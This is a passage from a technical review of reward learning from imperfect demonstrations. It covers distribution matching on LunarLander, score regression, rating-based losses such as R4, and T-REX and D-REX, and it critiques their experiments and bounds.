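The three added attempts make up only about 5% of the time steps in D101, but they presumably contain most of its clean landings. Without them, the network has to extrapolate the reward for landing from frames of poor and mediocre flying. If it extrapolates wrongly, training on the resulting reward function tends to drive the policy into situations that the reward network never saw, where the learned return is high and the true return is low, as Tien, He and colleagues (2022) describe in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*.

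It's hard to say which part of the extra information made the difference. The three attempts added high returns to the profile and may also have changed the labelled returns, because Haug and colleagues picked those by hand from near the top and bottom of each set. They could have separated these effects by adding the attempts while keeping the old labels, but they don't report doing so.

The paper reports that results varied across data sets, with near-optimal policies "in some cases", but doesn't say how many runs succeeded. Sets with a wide range of skill generally worked better than sets with, for example, only a few near-optimal attempts. According to the paper, this is because a new policy starts out flying at random, so the reward function has to be accurate in the states that bad pilots visit, and good pilots spend little time there.

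### Hovering, dropping and flying away

Some trained landers hovered, some dropped to the ground without using their engines, and others flew off the screen. Haug and colleagues note that all these policies still had much higher true returns than random ones, but don't explain why training produced them.

One possible cause is that every frame's reward is too high or too low by the same amount. The table shows the effect of such an error. The returns are rough undiscounted estimates from the constants in the code, for a lander that starts without a push. To stay in the air, the lander has to fire its main engine in a little over half of all frames, which subtracts about 0.17 points per frame on average.

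| Rewards | Land in 300 frames | Hover for 1,000 frames | Drop in 70 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 210 | −40 | −140 |
| 1 point more per frame | 510 | 960 | −70 |
| 2 points less per frame | −390 | −2,040 | −280 |

If the rewards are slightly too high, hovering is best because it lasts the longest. If they are too low, ending the attempt quickly is best, either by dropping or by leaving the screen. The same thing happened in the corridor, where adding 3 to every reward made pacing forever better than walking to the exit.

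A profile should help prevent this, since it fixes the average return. But Haug and colleagues normalised the target returns during training and didn't reverse this afterwards, reasoning that PPO was insensitive to scale. That is fine if they only divided the returns by a constant. But normalisation often subtracts the mean as well, which would have shifted the zero point, and PPO is sensitive to that.

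### The comparison with GAIL

GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains a second network to distinguish the learner's behaviour from the demonstrations, and rewards the learner for behaviour that this network classifies as demonstrated. Haug and colleagues ran GAIL on D101, and it failed to find a good policy.

This is expected, because about 95% of D101 is low- to medium-quality flying and GAIL imitates good and bad attempts alike. The result confirms that ordinary imitation is unsuitable for such data, but it doesn't show how the method compares with others that use information about quality.

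GAIL can do well on uneven demonstrations of a different kind. Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, recorded 100 LunarLander attempts by a single mediocre policy, with true returns from −196 to 284. They also collected attempts by non-expert people using a game controller, with returns from −419 to 303. Their own method rewards the learner for beating the demonstrations on several measures at once, such as speed and tilt. They also tested T-REX, which learns a reward function from ranked demonstrations. These are the average true returns:

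| | Recorded from a policy | Recorded from people |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out demonstrations | 113 | 173 |
| GAIL | 256 | −254 |
| T-REX, standard inputs | −171 | −569 |
| T-REX, hand-made features | 195 | −310 |
| Shah and colleagues' main version | 268 | 193 |

The human pilots had a higher average return than the policy, but all the methods in the table did worse with the pilots' recordings. Shah and colleagues suggest that people are harder to learn from because they fly in several styles and make irregular mistakes. Haug and colleagues took all their demonstrations from saved policies, so their results might have been worse with human demonstrations.

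The two T-REX rows also show how much the inputs matter. With demonstrations from the policy, replacing the standard inputs with hand-made features improved the average return by 366 points. Haug and colleagues also gave their network a short list of mostly relevant inputs. Seven of the eight features appear directly in Φ. Raw camera images would have been a harder test.

### With and without the profile

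In the most direct test of the profile's value, Haug and colleagues trained reward networks with and without it, using 20 or 50 ordered pairs. Every network also received four labelled returns. They repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and measured the Pearson correlation between the learned and true rewards, which is 1 when one is an increasing straight-line function of the other.

Networks trained without the profile did significantly worse unless they had more pairs and labelled returns. Training on pairs alone is essentially T-REX, so Haug and colleagues conclude that their method needs far fewer comparisons than T-REX, provided a profile is available.

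The networks with the profile had much more information than those without it. The profile was made from the true return of every suffix in the demonstrations, while the other networks had 20 or 50 comparisons and four numbers. For a set the size of D125, a histogram with 20 to 50 bins can hold as much information as roughly 240 to 560 yes-or-no answers, and each comparison supplies at most one. The extra information was almost certain to help, as long as it was relevant.

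The experiment shows that the values and spacing of the returns can help a small network find the right reward function, as the theory for simple reward functions suggests. It wasn't obvious that a profile would improve the correlation, because a profile contains no information about which suffix is better than which.

But the experiment doesn't show that asking for a profile is a good use of an expert's time. Showing that would require comparing methods that use the same amount of expert effort. For example, an expert could score 200 randomly chosen suffixes, and one network could train on a histogram of the scores while another trained on the scores themselves. Since the histogram doesn't record which suffix got which score, a profile is mainly useful if experts can estimate one without scoring individual suffixes.

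The experiments also tested two reward functions trained on D125, one with 50 pairs and one with 20, on a large set of new attempts. These attempts came from policies trained by PPO with various settings, and each lasted at most 1,000 steps. This is a better test than using the training demonstrations, although it covers only PPO policies.

### Noise in the profile

To imitate the errors a real expert's profile would contain, Haug and colleagues multiplied the true returns by random factors before making the histogram. The factors came from a bell curve centred on 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, 0.5 or 1. They found that noise clearly worsened the match with the true reward, but small amounts seemed tolerable.

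The highest setting is severe. If each return gets its own factor and the original returns average zero, the noise has these effects:

| Standard deviation of the factor | Returns that change sign | Increase in the profile's spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Almost none | 0.5% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 12% |
| 1 | 16% | 41% |

The lowest setting barely changes the histogram, because errors in individual returns mostly cancel out when thousands of them go into the same bins. Results at this setting are therefore weak evidence that the method tolerates human error.

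People also make systematic errors, which don't average out. A judge who admires smooth flying might rate every hovering attempt near the top of the scale, and a strict one might mark everything down. Either would move weight from one part of the profile to another, and scoring more suffixes wouldn't correct it. The experiment included no such bias. The noise it used multiplied returns by a random factor, which leaves returns near zero almost unchanged, whereas a person would probably find middling attempts the hardest to score. The pairs and labelled returns apparently had no noise.

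### The discount factor

The last experiment compared γ values of 0, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. Haug and colleagues report that higher values tended to give reward functions closer to the true one. They find this surprising because with γ = 0 the profile describes the single-step rewards that the network is trying to learn. Their explanation is that matching the returns restricts the reward function more tightly as γ grows.

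The landing bonus shows how this could work. With γ = 0, the bonus affects the return of only one suffix in a 300-frame landing. With γ = 0.9, it adds at least 1 point to the returns of the last 44 suffixes, or about 15% of the attempt. This puts much more of the profile's weight at high returns. A candidate reward function can match that only if whole sequences of frames lead up to high reward.

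Even γ = 0.9 gives too little weight to later rewards for this task. The simulator runs at 50 frames per second, so 44 frames is less than a second. For an attempt that lands after 300 frames, the bonus adds practically nothing to the return from the first frame. If an expert used γ = 0.9 to compare two such attempts from the beginning, the comparison would depend almost entirely on the first second. Labels on suffixes near the end would be more useful for teaching the network to land. Haug and colleagues didn't test γ = 0.99, with which the bonus would still add 5 points to the return from the first frame.

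The paper is also inconsistent about what the plot for γ shows. According to the text, it shows the L1 distance between the learned and true reward functions, which is the average size of the difference. According to the caption, it shows the Pearson correlation. These measures can disagree, because doubling every learned reward or adding a constant to it changes the L1 distance but not the correlation.

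The correlation is probably the more sensible choice for networks trained on normalised returns, but it can't detect errors in the overall level. In the table of landing, hovering and dropping, all three rows have a frame-by-frame correlation of 1 with the true rewards, yet a different policy scores highest in each row. The ablations would have been more informative if Haug and colleagues had also trained policies on the learned rewards and reported how often those policies landed.

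### Later work on the same task

No independent replication of these experiments seems to have appeared. The closest later test with human judgements is in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026). One of the researchers watched 148 pairs of LunarLander clips and chose the better attempt in each pair. The team then learned the weights of a reward function from those choices, without a profile, and trained policies on it.

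With the same kind of pair loss that Haug and colleagues used, the policies landed on the pad in 50% of attempts on average. The average was 70% with a different loss, which largely ignores pairs that the network gets badly wrong, but the difference was not statistically significant over ten seeds. Policies trained on the simulator's own reward landed every time.

Muslimani and colleagues also asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to set the eight weights by hand. Five saw only the returns their weights gave the clips, and policies trained on their final reward functions landed on the pad 20% of the time. The other six also saw a score for how well their weights agreed with the expert's choices, and their policies landed on the pad 63% of the time.

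A profile could improve considerably on these figures, even on a task this small. They aren't directly comparable with the 2020 results, because this version of the task has continuous engine controls and is scored by landings instead of returns. A natural next experiment would be to also ask the person who judged the 148 pairs for a profile.

Two of the three original authors later took a different approach to varied demonstrations. In *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (2024), Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann assume that all the demonstrators are nearly optimal but have different preferences, such as different routes to the same goal. Their method penalises reward functions that fit some demonstrators much better than others, so that the network learns what the demonstrators have in common. They tested it in a grid world and on simulated walking robots,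 including some with altered body weights and friction. The method doesn't use a profile, and it assumes good demonstrators, which the 2020 method was designed not to require.

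## Ratings and scores as alternatives to a distribution

A profile describes a set of demonstrations as a whole, so it does not show how good each one is. An alternative that provides this information is to grade each demonstration with a number or a label such as "good" or "bad".

### Regression on scores

El Asri, Geist and colleagues (2016), in *Score-based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, treat an expert's score as a noisy measurement of a trajectory's return. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of features of the state. Returns are then weighted sums too, so ordinary least-squares regression can find the weights:

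minimise (1/n) Σ (vᵢ − θ·μᵢ)²,

where vᵢ is the score of trajectory i, μᵢ is its list of discounted feature totals, and θ is the list of weights.

In the five-state example, scores of 1.5 for ABC and 1 for DE give only two equations for five unknown rewards. Scoring BC, C and E as well determines all five. A profile contains the same five scores but leaves 120 possible reward functions.

Regression is also less affected by an expert's errors, because independent errors average out. El Asri and colleagues prove that the squared error shrinks in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of features and n the number of scored trajectories. In the earlier example, the expert's scoring errors had a standard deviation of 1.5, and matching the profile left a typical error of 0.5 even with a perfect order and unlimited scores. Regression with eight features reduces the typical error to 0.5 with about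 72 scores and to 0.25 with 288. This assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features.

El Asri and colleagues tested the method in small random environments with 100 states. A program scored a random policy's attempts, added noise to each score and rounded it to a whole number. As the number of scored attempts rose from 100 to 1,000, the learned policies came steadily closer to optimal. The researchers also compared the method with Projection, an older method that needs good demonstrations but no scores. Projection needed demonstrators who acted optimally in about 60% of states to match regression on 300 scored attempts, and in about 80% of states to match regression on 500.

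They then applied the method to a voice assistant that schedules appointments. Real users had rated their conversations from 1 to 10, and a model fitted to those ratings scored simulated conversations. A policy learned from 1,500 simulated conversations took 4.8 turns per conversation, against 6.5 for a handwritten policy. The predicted user rating rose from 8.27 to 8.45, although the measure of task completion fell from 0.88 to 0.79. The same model produced both the training scores and the predicted ratings, so real users might not have noticed an improvement.

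### How coarse can the scores be?

Burchfiel, Tomasi and Parr (2016), in *Distance Minimization for Reward Learning from Scored Trajectories*, study the same method, which they credit to a 2013 paper by El Asri and others. They prove that if no score is wrong by more than δ, and the regression fits every score to within ε, the learned policy's expected return is at most 2(δ + ε) below the best possible.

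The guarantee holds only if the average feature totals of the best policy and of the learned policy are each a mixture of the feature totals in the scored trajectories. LunarLander demonstrations with no good landings would probably fail this condition, however accurately someone scored them.

Rounding the scores adds an error of at most half the gap between adjacent levels of the scale. Burchfiel and colleagues tested its effect in a navigation task on a satellite photograph, where roads had high rewards and trees low ones. A program again supplied the scores. With 30 random routes and only five possible scores, the learned policy achieved over 80% of the best possible return. In another test, they multiplied each score by a random factor between 0 and 2, and nine routes were enough to reach almost 80%. These percentages are slightly inflated, because the measure first shifts all rewards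 so that the lowest is zero, which gives even a poor policy some credit.

### Sorting returns into classes

If five levels are enough, the expert may not need numbers at all. White, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Rating-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show a person one short clip at a time and ask for a label from a fixed list, such as "bad", "ok" or "good". Their method trains a reward network on these labels as follows:

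1. Compute the network's return for every rated clip, and rescale the returns so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.
2. Sort the rescaled returns and draw boundaries between the classes. If the person rated 20 clips "bad", the first boundary goes halfway between the 20th and 21st returns, and so on up the list.
3. Calculate the probability of each label for each clip. For a clip with a rescaled return r, the probability of class i is

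Qᵢ = exp(−k(r − Bᵢ)(r − Bᵢ₊₁)) / Σⱼ exp(−k(r − Bⱼ)(r − Bⱼ₊₁)),

where Bᵢ and Bᵢ₊₁ are the boundaries of the class, and a higher k means more consistent ratings.

4. Adjust the network to reduce the loss, which is the sum of −log Q for the labels that the person actually gave.

Step 2 is a coarse form of distribution matching because it makes the share of clips in each class equal the share the person put there. White and colleagues do this because some people are stricter than others. But the boundaries move to fit whatever returns the network produces, so any network can meet this requirement. All the learning comes from step 4, which compares each clip with its own label.

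Suppose an expert rates the suffixes in the five-state example. The table compares the true returns with two other sets. The shuffled returns come from one of the 120 reward functions that match the profile perfectly, and the bunched returns are the same for any two suffixes with the same label.

| Suffix | Rating | True returns | Shuffled returns | Bunched returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | Good | 4 | 1 | 4 |
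| BC | Good | 3 | 1.5 | 4 |
| E | Ok | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| ABC | Bad | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| DE | Bad | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| W₁ from the profile | | 0 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Rating loss with k = 30 | | 0.57 | 56.8 | 0.02 |

The profile can't distinguish the true returns from the shuffled ones, whereas the rating loss is much higher for the shuffled ones. But the rating loss is lower for the bunched returns than for the true ones.

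### The objection to the rating loss

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) argue in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* that the loss pulls every return towards the midpoint of its class, and can therefore exclude the true reward function even when the ratings contain no mistakes.

Only the classes between the top and bottom pull returns towards a point near their middle, so the midpoint isn't quite the right description. If we multiply out the brackets in the formula for Qᵢ, every exponent contains the same term, −kr², which cancels. The probability of the correct label then keeps rising until r reaches 1 in the top class and until r reaches 0 in the bottom class. The objection still holds, because each class has a single return at which the probability of its label is highest, and two "good" clips with different true returns can't both have it.

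### Learning only the order

Kharyal and colleagues propose R4, which constrains only the order of the returns. At each training step, it draws one trajectory from each rating class, computes their returns under the reward network, and ranks these returns from 0 upwards. The loss is the average squared difference between the ranks and the ratings.

In one example, three trajectories have ratings of 1, 2 and 0, and the network's returns put them at ranks 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or about 0.67. It is zero only when the ranks match the ratings.

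A small change in a return usually leaves every rank the same, so ordinary ranks provide no useful gradient for training the network. R4 therefore uses soft ranks, which change gradually as the returns change. For returns of 3.2, 1.0 and 4.5, the ordinary ranks are 1, 0 and 2, while soft ranks might be 1.5, 0.7 and 2.5. A setting controls how closely the soft ranks follow the ordinary ones.

Kharyal and colleagues prove that R4's set of solutions is complete and minimal, meaning that it contains every available reward function that puts higher-rated trajectories above lower-rated ones, including the true one, and no others. The proof assumes that the ratings are free of mistakes, that the network can represent the true reward, and that the soft ranks are exact. A second version allows small errors in the ranks, up to about 0.39 with five classes.

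If the ratings are noisy, the loss favours ranks that match each trajectory's average rating. Random mistakes then do little harm as long as better trajectories get higher ratings on average. A consistent bias that reverses the averages would still cause the network to learn the wrong ranking.

"Minimal" is relative to the information in the ratings, which doesn't include the size of the gaps between returns. In the table above, R4's loss with exact ranks is 0 for both the true and the bunched returns, and 2.67 for the shuffled ones. Replacing the returns of 4 and 3 with 4,000 and 3,000 would also give a loss of 0.

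Ratings and a profile therefore complement each other. The five ratings narrow the 120 reward functions that match the profile to 4, because only the order of the two "good" suffixes and the order of the two "bad" ones remain unknown. A few ratings also order many pairs. If 100 ratings fall evenly into five classes, they order 4,000 of the 4,950 possible pairs, whereas Haug and colleagues typically used 10 to 50 pairs. The information in these 4,000 orderings overlaps heavily, but the comparison still favours ratings. Replacing the pair loss with R4's loss would be an easy change to the 2020 method.

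### How the methods compare in tests

White and colleagues compared ratings with pairwise preferences on simulated robots. When a program supplied the labels, ratings did better than preferences on a walking robot with five or six rating classes, and on a four-legged robot with two or three. One of the researchers also rated clips of a running robot using between two and eight classes. Three to seven classes worked better than two or eight, though each number of classes was tested in only three runs.

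They then recruited 20 people who were new to the tasks. Each spent 30 minutes rating clips and 30 minutes choosing between pairs. The participants gave about 14 ratings a minute but only 8.7 preferences, and found rating less demanding. Policies learned from the ratings performed similarly to or better than those learned from preferences. The clips lasted one or two seconds and there were only two rating classes, so people would probably be slower with longer clips and a finer scale.

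Kharyal and colleagues tested R4 against the older rating loss on three simulated robots, using the same ratings for both. On each robot, R4 led to significantly faster learning or a higher final return. They also compared R4 with the older loss and three preference methods in six further tasks. Learning was significantly faster with R4 than with all four alternatives in three tasks, and the final return was higher in four tasks.

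The first comparison is the cleaner test of the loss because only the loss differed. In the second, R4 also chose clips and scheduled rating requests in its own way. But each method could make the same number of requests, and a preference requires watching two clips, so the preference methods used more of the imaginary judge's time.

### Putting numbers on the labels

A third approach turns the labels into numerical targets. *Multi-Task Reward Learning from Human Ratings* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) adds a regression loss to the older rating loss and adjusts the weight of each during training. The regression target for a clip is log(1 + αS), where S is the clip's rating summed over its steps and α = 0.5. For a 50-step clip, ratings of 0, 1, 2 and 3 become targets of 0, 3.26, 3.93 and 4.33.

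In six simulated tasks with 2,000 computer-generated ratings, the combined loss consistently beat the older one. With the right number of classes, it also beat PPO trained on the simulator's own reward. But finding that number required trying several, which would be hard without access to the true reward.

The formula makes the step from 0 to 1 about eight times as large as the step from 2 to 3. Wu and colleagues chose it to keep training stable, and the ratings don't justify that spacing. A profile could provide better spacing. In the five-state example, the two "bad" suffixes must have the profile's two lowest values, 1 and 1.5, so their average return is 1.25. The "ok" suffix has a return of 2, and the "good" ones average 3.5.

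Ratings can also help after the reward network is finished. *Human-Inspired Multi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, White and colleagues, 2025) adds a term to policy training that pushes the policy away from low-rated clips, most strongly from the worst ones. A profile can't be used this way because it doesn't identify the bad clips.

Kharyal and colleagues mention that some recent reward models for language models also learn from graded feedback instead of plain preferences. Subasic and colleagues' results with AI judges showed that the distribution of such grades would not be enough on its own.

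### What eight raters did

Kharyal and colleagues also ran a study with eight people. It is the closest evidence on whether people could supply a profile. The participants watched clips of a robot arm reaching for a target, a one-legged robot hopping, or both. They could choose how many classes to use, add more as they went, and skip clips they were unsure about. The researchers trained reward networks on 100 ratings per person for each task.

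R4 worked well with these ratings. On the hopping task, its policies had an average true return of 1,410, against 724 for the older loss. Participants also found the work easy, with an average workload of 2.05 on a scale from 1 to 7, although the first three didn't take the survey.

The ratings themselves are less encouraging for anyone who wants a profile:

- People used between 4 and 12 classes. Two of them could therefore produce very different histograms for the same clips.
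- The classes were very uneven, and some contained a single clip. A profile with most of its weight in one bin gives little information about the returns inside that bin.
- People often gave different ratings to clips with similar true returns.

The last point could reflect mistakes, or people may have noticed qualities that the simulator's reward ignores. Kharyal and colleagues favour the second explanation. If they are right, a profile based on one person's ratings would correctly describe that person's standards, but a profile combining several people's ratings would mix different standards. The instructions described what good and bad behaviour looked like, so people without that guidance might differ even more.

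R4 avoids most of these problems because it uses only the order of one person's labels. Profile matching also needs the proportion in each class and the distances between classes to be right. A histogram of labels doesn't contain those distances, so the judge would still have to assign a return to each class.

### Can people describe a whole distribution?

The participants in that study rated clips individually and did not estimate the overall histogram. In separate psychology research, people who watched 100 numbers flash past could reproduce the distribution fairly accurately by building a histogram on a screen out of 100 markers. They did worse when they had to state its average or percentiles directly. An expert should therefore probably draw a profile as a histogram instead of stating its average or percentiles. Judging a surgeon's movements is much harder than reading a number, though,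 so the expert's histogram would also contain errors of judgement.

Soll, Palley and colleagues found in *Overconfidence in probability distributions* that the distributions people give for real-world quantities have roughly the right spread. They call people overconfident for not widening their answers enough to allow for uncertainty about where the distribution lies. This failure is useful for a profile, which should show only how much the demonstrations vary. Widening it to express the expert's doubts would stretch the learned returns. An expert could still put the whole histogram too high or too low, but a few labelled returns might reveal that.

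Research in workplace psychology is closer to the task of judging performance. *Distributional Ratings, Judgment Decomposition, and Their Impact on Interrater Agreement* describes a distributional rating scheme in which raters estimate how often a person's behaviour falls into each class, from ineffective to effective. *Accuracy and its determinants in distributional assessment* (Kane, 2000) reported moderate to high accuracy for such a scheme, on the component of accuracy that Kane considers the right one for judging a rating method.

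A master's thesis at Colorado State University, *Rating Accuracy and Cognitive Load Associated with the Distributional Assessment Model* (2011), compared distributional ratings with traditional ones. Raters who gave distributions agreed with each other more and were slightly more accurate, but the gain in accuracy was too small to matter much in practice. They also found the task more mentally demanding, which was the opposite of what supporters of the scheme had expected. This counts against Haug and colleagues' belief that a profile would be much easier to provide, although they were comparing it with labelling many separate states, while the thesis compared it with a handful of overall ratings.

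### When a distribution is cheaper

At 14 ratings a minute, grading all 21,000 suffixes in one of the LunarLander sets would take about 25 hours, but grading a random sample of 200 would take about 14 minutes. If 30% of all suffixes belong in a certain class, a sample of that size typically estimates the share to within about 3 percentage points. A profile therefore saves much less time than it would if every suffix had to be graded.

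A distribution therefore takes less work to obtain than ratings or scores only when it already exists, or when someone can estimate it without watching the recordings. For example, a hospital may know how often a certain kind of operation goes well, but have removed the details that link each result to a recording. A surgeon who has trained hundreds of students may know roughly how skill is distributed among them.

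A distribution can also help when an expert's standards drift. White and colleagues warn that people may rate inconsistently as they get tired, and participants in the R4 study could extend their scale when they came across something worse than anything they had seen so far. Someone who describes the whole set at the end can apply one standard to all of it. Similarly, when a school grades on a curve, it fixes the share of students who get each grade, and the teacher only has to rank them.

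Apart from the order itself, the most important thing lost is the ability to check the result. With 200 individual grades, the expert can keep 50 out of training and see whether the reward network predicts them. A profile only allows a check of whether the returns of other recordings have the right distribution, and a network that ranks those recordings backwards can pass that test.

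## Whether a trained policy can exceed the demonstrators

The best LunarLander policy that Haug and colleagues trained did slightly better than its best demonstration. Imitation alone would not normally produce this result, because it trains a policy only to match the demonstrators. A reward function can score behaviour that nobody demonstrated, so reinforcement learning can search for behaviour that scores higher.

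### Where an improvement can come from

Beating the demonstrators' average can be easy. If thirty of a hundred novices in the corridor reach the exit and seventy fall into the pit, their average return is −10.8. A policy that always walks to the exit gets 6.2, and it does only what some novice already did. But beating the average can mean little. Pacing forever has a return of −10, so a walker trained on the faulty reward function from earlier, which favours pacing, beats the novices' average without ever reaching the exit.

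A policy can beat the best demonstration by combining parts of different attempts. Suppose a course has two stages and γ is 1. One demonstrator earns 5 on the first stage and 1 on the second, and another earns 1 and then 5. Both have a return of 6, but a policy that copies the first demonstrator in stage one and the second in stage two earns 10. This is higher than any return in the profile, yet the reward function only has to be right about states that a demonstrator visited.

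The other way to exceed the demonstrators is to reach states that none of them visited, as when a robot learns to run faster than any of its examples. The profile contains no information about such states, because it constrains only the returns of suffixes in the demonstrations and ends at the highest of those returns. The reward of a new state depends on how the network extrapolates, and two networks that match the profile equally well can extrapolate in opposite directions.

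### How accurate the reward has to be

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, prove that a trained policy beats the demonstrators' average if

J(π*) − J(D) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ).

The terms are:

- J(π*) is the expected true return of the best possible policy, and J(D) is the average true return of the demonstrations. The left side is therefore the room for improvement.
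- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest error that the learned reward function makes in any state.
- ε_Φ compares the trained policy with the best one. The theorem treats the learned reward as a weighted sum of features, with weights whose absolute values add up to at most 1. For each feature, take the difference between the discounted totals that the two policies collect. ε_Φ is the largest of these differences.

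The second term on the right covers the worst case, in which the learned reward is too low wherever the best policy goes and too high wherever the trained policy goes. An error of ‖ε‖∞ at every step adds up to at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) over a whole attempt, and the bound doubles because this error can affect the estimated returns of both policies.

The first term covers a trained policy that falls short of the best one even by the learned reward's own standard. If reinforcement learning finds the best policy for the learned reward, there is no such shortfall and we can drop this term. With γ = 0.9, the room for improvement then has to exceed 20 times the largest error. In the corridor, this gives:

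| Novices who reach the exit | Average return | Room for improvement | Largest error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −10.8 | 17.0 | 0.85 |
| 60% | −3.5 | 9.7 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 3.8 | 2.4 | 0.12 |

Bad demonstrators are easier to beat, so a policy can exceed them despite larger errors. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the policy will beat the best demonstration. That is impossible in this example because some novices already walk straight to the exit.

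The condition is sufficient but far from necessary. Changing the pit's reward from −20 to +5 is an error of 25, about 30 times the allowance in the first row, and the best policy still walks to the exit. LunarLander is a more extreme case. The reward network can't distinguish the frame that earns the landing bonus of 100 from the still frames just before it, so its reward must be wrong by about 50 for at least one of them. With γ = 0.99, an error of 50 would require 10,000 points of room for improvement, but good and bad attempts differ by only a few hundred. The lander succeeded even though the condition didn't guarantee it.

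Matching a profile doesn't ensure the accuracy that the theorem needs. If every suffix's learned return were within 0.1 of the true one and γ were 0.9, the learned rewards of visited states would be within 0.19 of the true rewards, because a state's reward is G_t − γG_(t+1). With errors of that size, the theorem would require 3.8 points of room for improvement over the demonstrators. But a small Wasserstein distance doesn't ensure that individual returns are this accurate, and the theorem also counts errors in states that no demonstration includes.

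### T-REX

The main evidence that trained policies can beat their best demonstrations comes from T-REX. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method a year before profile matching. T-REX trains a reward network on ranked demonstrations with the pair loss, then trains a policy on the learned reward.

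The T-REX experiments used 12 attempts at each of eight Atari video games, recorded at different points in a policy's training and ranked by true score. Ranking 12 attempts takes at most 66 comparisons. To get more training data, T-REX cuts the attempts into short clips and labels a clip from a higher-ranked attempt as better than one from a lower-ranked attempt. Many of these labels are wrong, but there are thousands of them. The experiments also hid the on-screen score so that the network couldn't simply read it.

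The trained policies beat the best demonstration in seven of the eight games. The table also includes D-REX, a later version that doesn't need a human ranking:

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX policy | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Hero | 13,235 | 0 | not tested | not tested |
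| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

These figures are better than a typical training run would produce, because each is the average score of the best of three runs. Most of the demonstrations were also very poor, so there was plenty of room to improve on them.

A policy can score highly even when the network hasn't learned the game's true objective. On Q*bert, the learned returns of new attempts matched the true returns poorly, but the policy scored repeatedly by luring an enemy off the edge. On Pong, the network learned to assign higher returns to long, close games.

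On simulated robots, whether the trained policy beat the best demonstration depended on the task. Given nine poor attempts at HalfCheetah, a running task, T-REX produced a policy that covered a distance of 46.9, against 12.5 for the best demonstration. Given 24 attempts, some of them better, it covered 143.4, against 89.9. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the policy trained on a set of 40 attempts covered only 7.3, against 54.6 for the best demonstration. On Hopper, a one-legged robot, the imitation method GAIL beat the best demonstration with all three sets of attempts, and beat T-REX with one of them.

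Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX with human players and human judges. Using 12 attempts by novice players in each of five games, it beat the best novice in Q*bert, Space Invaders and Video Pinball. It lost to the best novice in Ms Pacman and in Montezuma's Revenge, where it scored 0 against 2,600. Like Hero, these two games involve finding a way through a maze while pursuing several goals. In a separate test, paid online workers compared the original computer-generated attempts. Their majority choices were right for 59% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games.

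### Rankings from added noise

D-REX creates its own ranking. It first trains a policy to copy the demonstrations, then makes this policy choose random actions some of the time. It ranks attempts with less randomness higher and uses T-REX to learn a reward function from the ranking. The reasoning is that whatever becomes more common as randomness increases is probably bad.

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, using one demonstration for each of the two robot tasks and ten for each of the seven games. Pong was the exception, and the Q*bert score came from a known loophole in the game. To check whether the learned reward was just a bonus for staying alive, Brown and colleagues trained other policies with a reward of +1 for every step. D-REX did better than these policies in every game except Pong.

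D-REX assumes that the demonstrators are better than random, which isn't true of the hundred novices in the corridor. A walker who chooses each step at random averages a return of −6.6, while the novices average −10.8. Adding noise to a policy that imitates the novices would therefore improve it, so D-REX would rank the attempts in the wrong order and probably reward falling into the pit. A profile and a few labels could prevent this, because the expert judges the attempts directly.

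Brown and colleagues also argue that rankings are very informative. If each comparison rules out half the remaining wrong reward functions, seven comparisons rule out 99% of them. They acknowledge that truly random constraints on the reward aren't available in practice. Real comparisons rule out fewer wrong reward functions than this, because once the network has the main features right, most new pairs only confirm what it has learned.

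### Using the size of the differences

Two methods from 2023 also estimate how much better one attempt is than another, using the noise levels in D-REX.

Li, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*, assume that the difference between two attempts' returns is proportional to the difference in noise. If one attempt has 20% random actions, another 30% and a third 90%, the network should represent the first two as similar and the third as very different. Their reward network is also a transformer, which looks at several consecutive steps together. These are average true returns over three runs:

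| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | New method without the distance term | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,129 | 1,724 | 1,898 | 4,956 |
| Hopper | 1,319 | 1,316 | 1,421 | 2,073 |
| Beam Rider | 1,092 | 4,675 | 5,321 | 6,157 |
| Pong | 20 | 1.3 | 19.8 | 17.8 |
| Seaquest | 780 | 773 | 818 | 995 |
| Space Invaders | 880 | 806 | 1,388 | 1,641 |

The distance term made a large difference on HalfCheetah and helped on every task in the table except Pong. This is indirect evidence that a profile could help policies outperform their demonstrators, since a profile also contains information about spacing. A profile might be the better source of that information, because Li and colleagues prove only that similar policies have similar returns. Their assumption of proportionality ignores the fact that very different policies can also have similar returns.

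D-REX also looks weaker in the table than in its original paper. Including the additional tests on Breakout and Q*bert, it beat the best demonstration in only four of eight tasks. The demonstrations differed from those in the original paper, and the scores here are averages over all runs instead of the best run's score.

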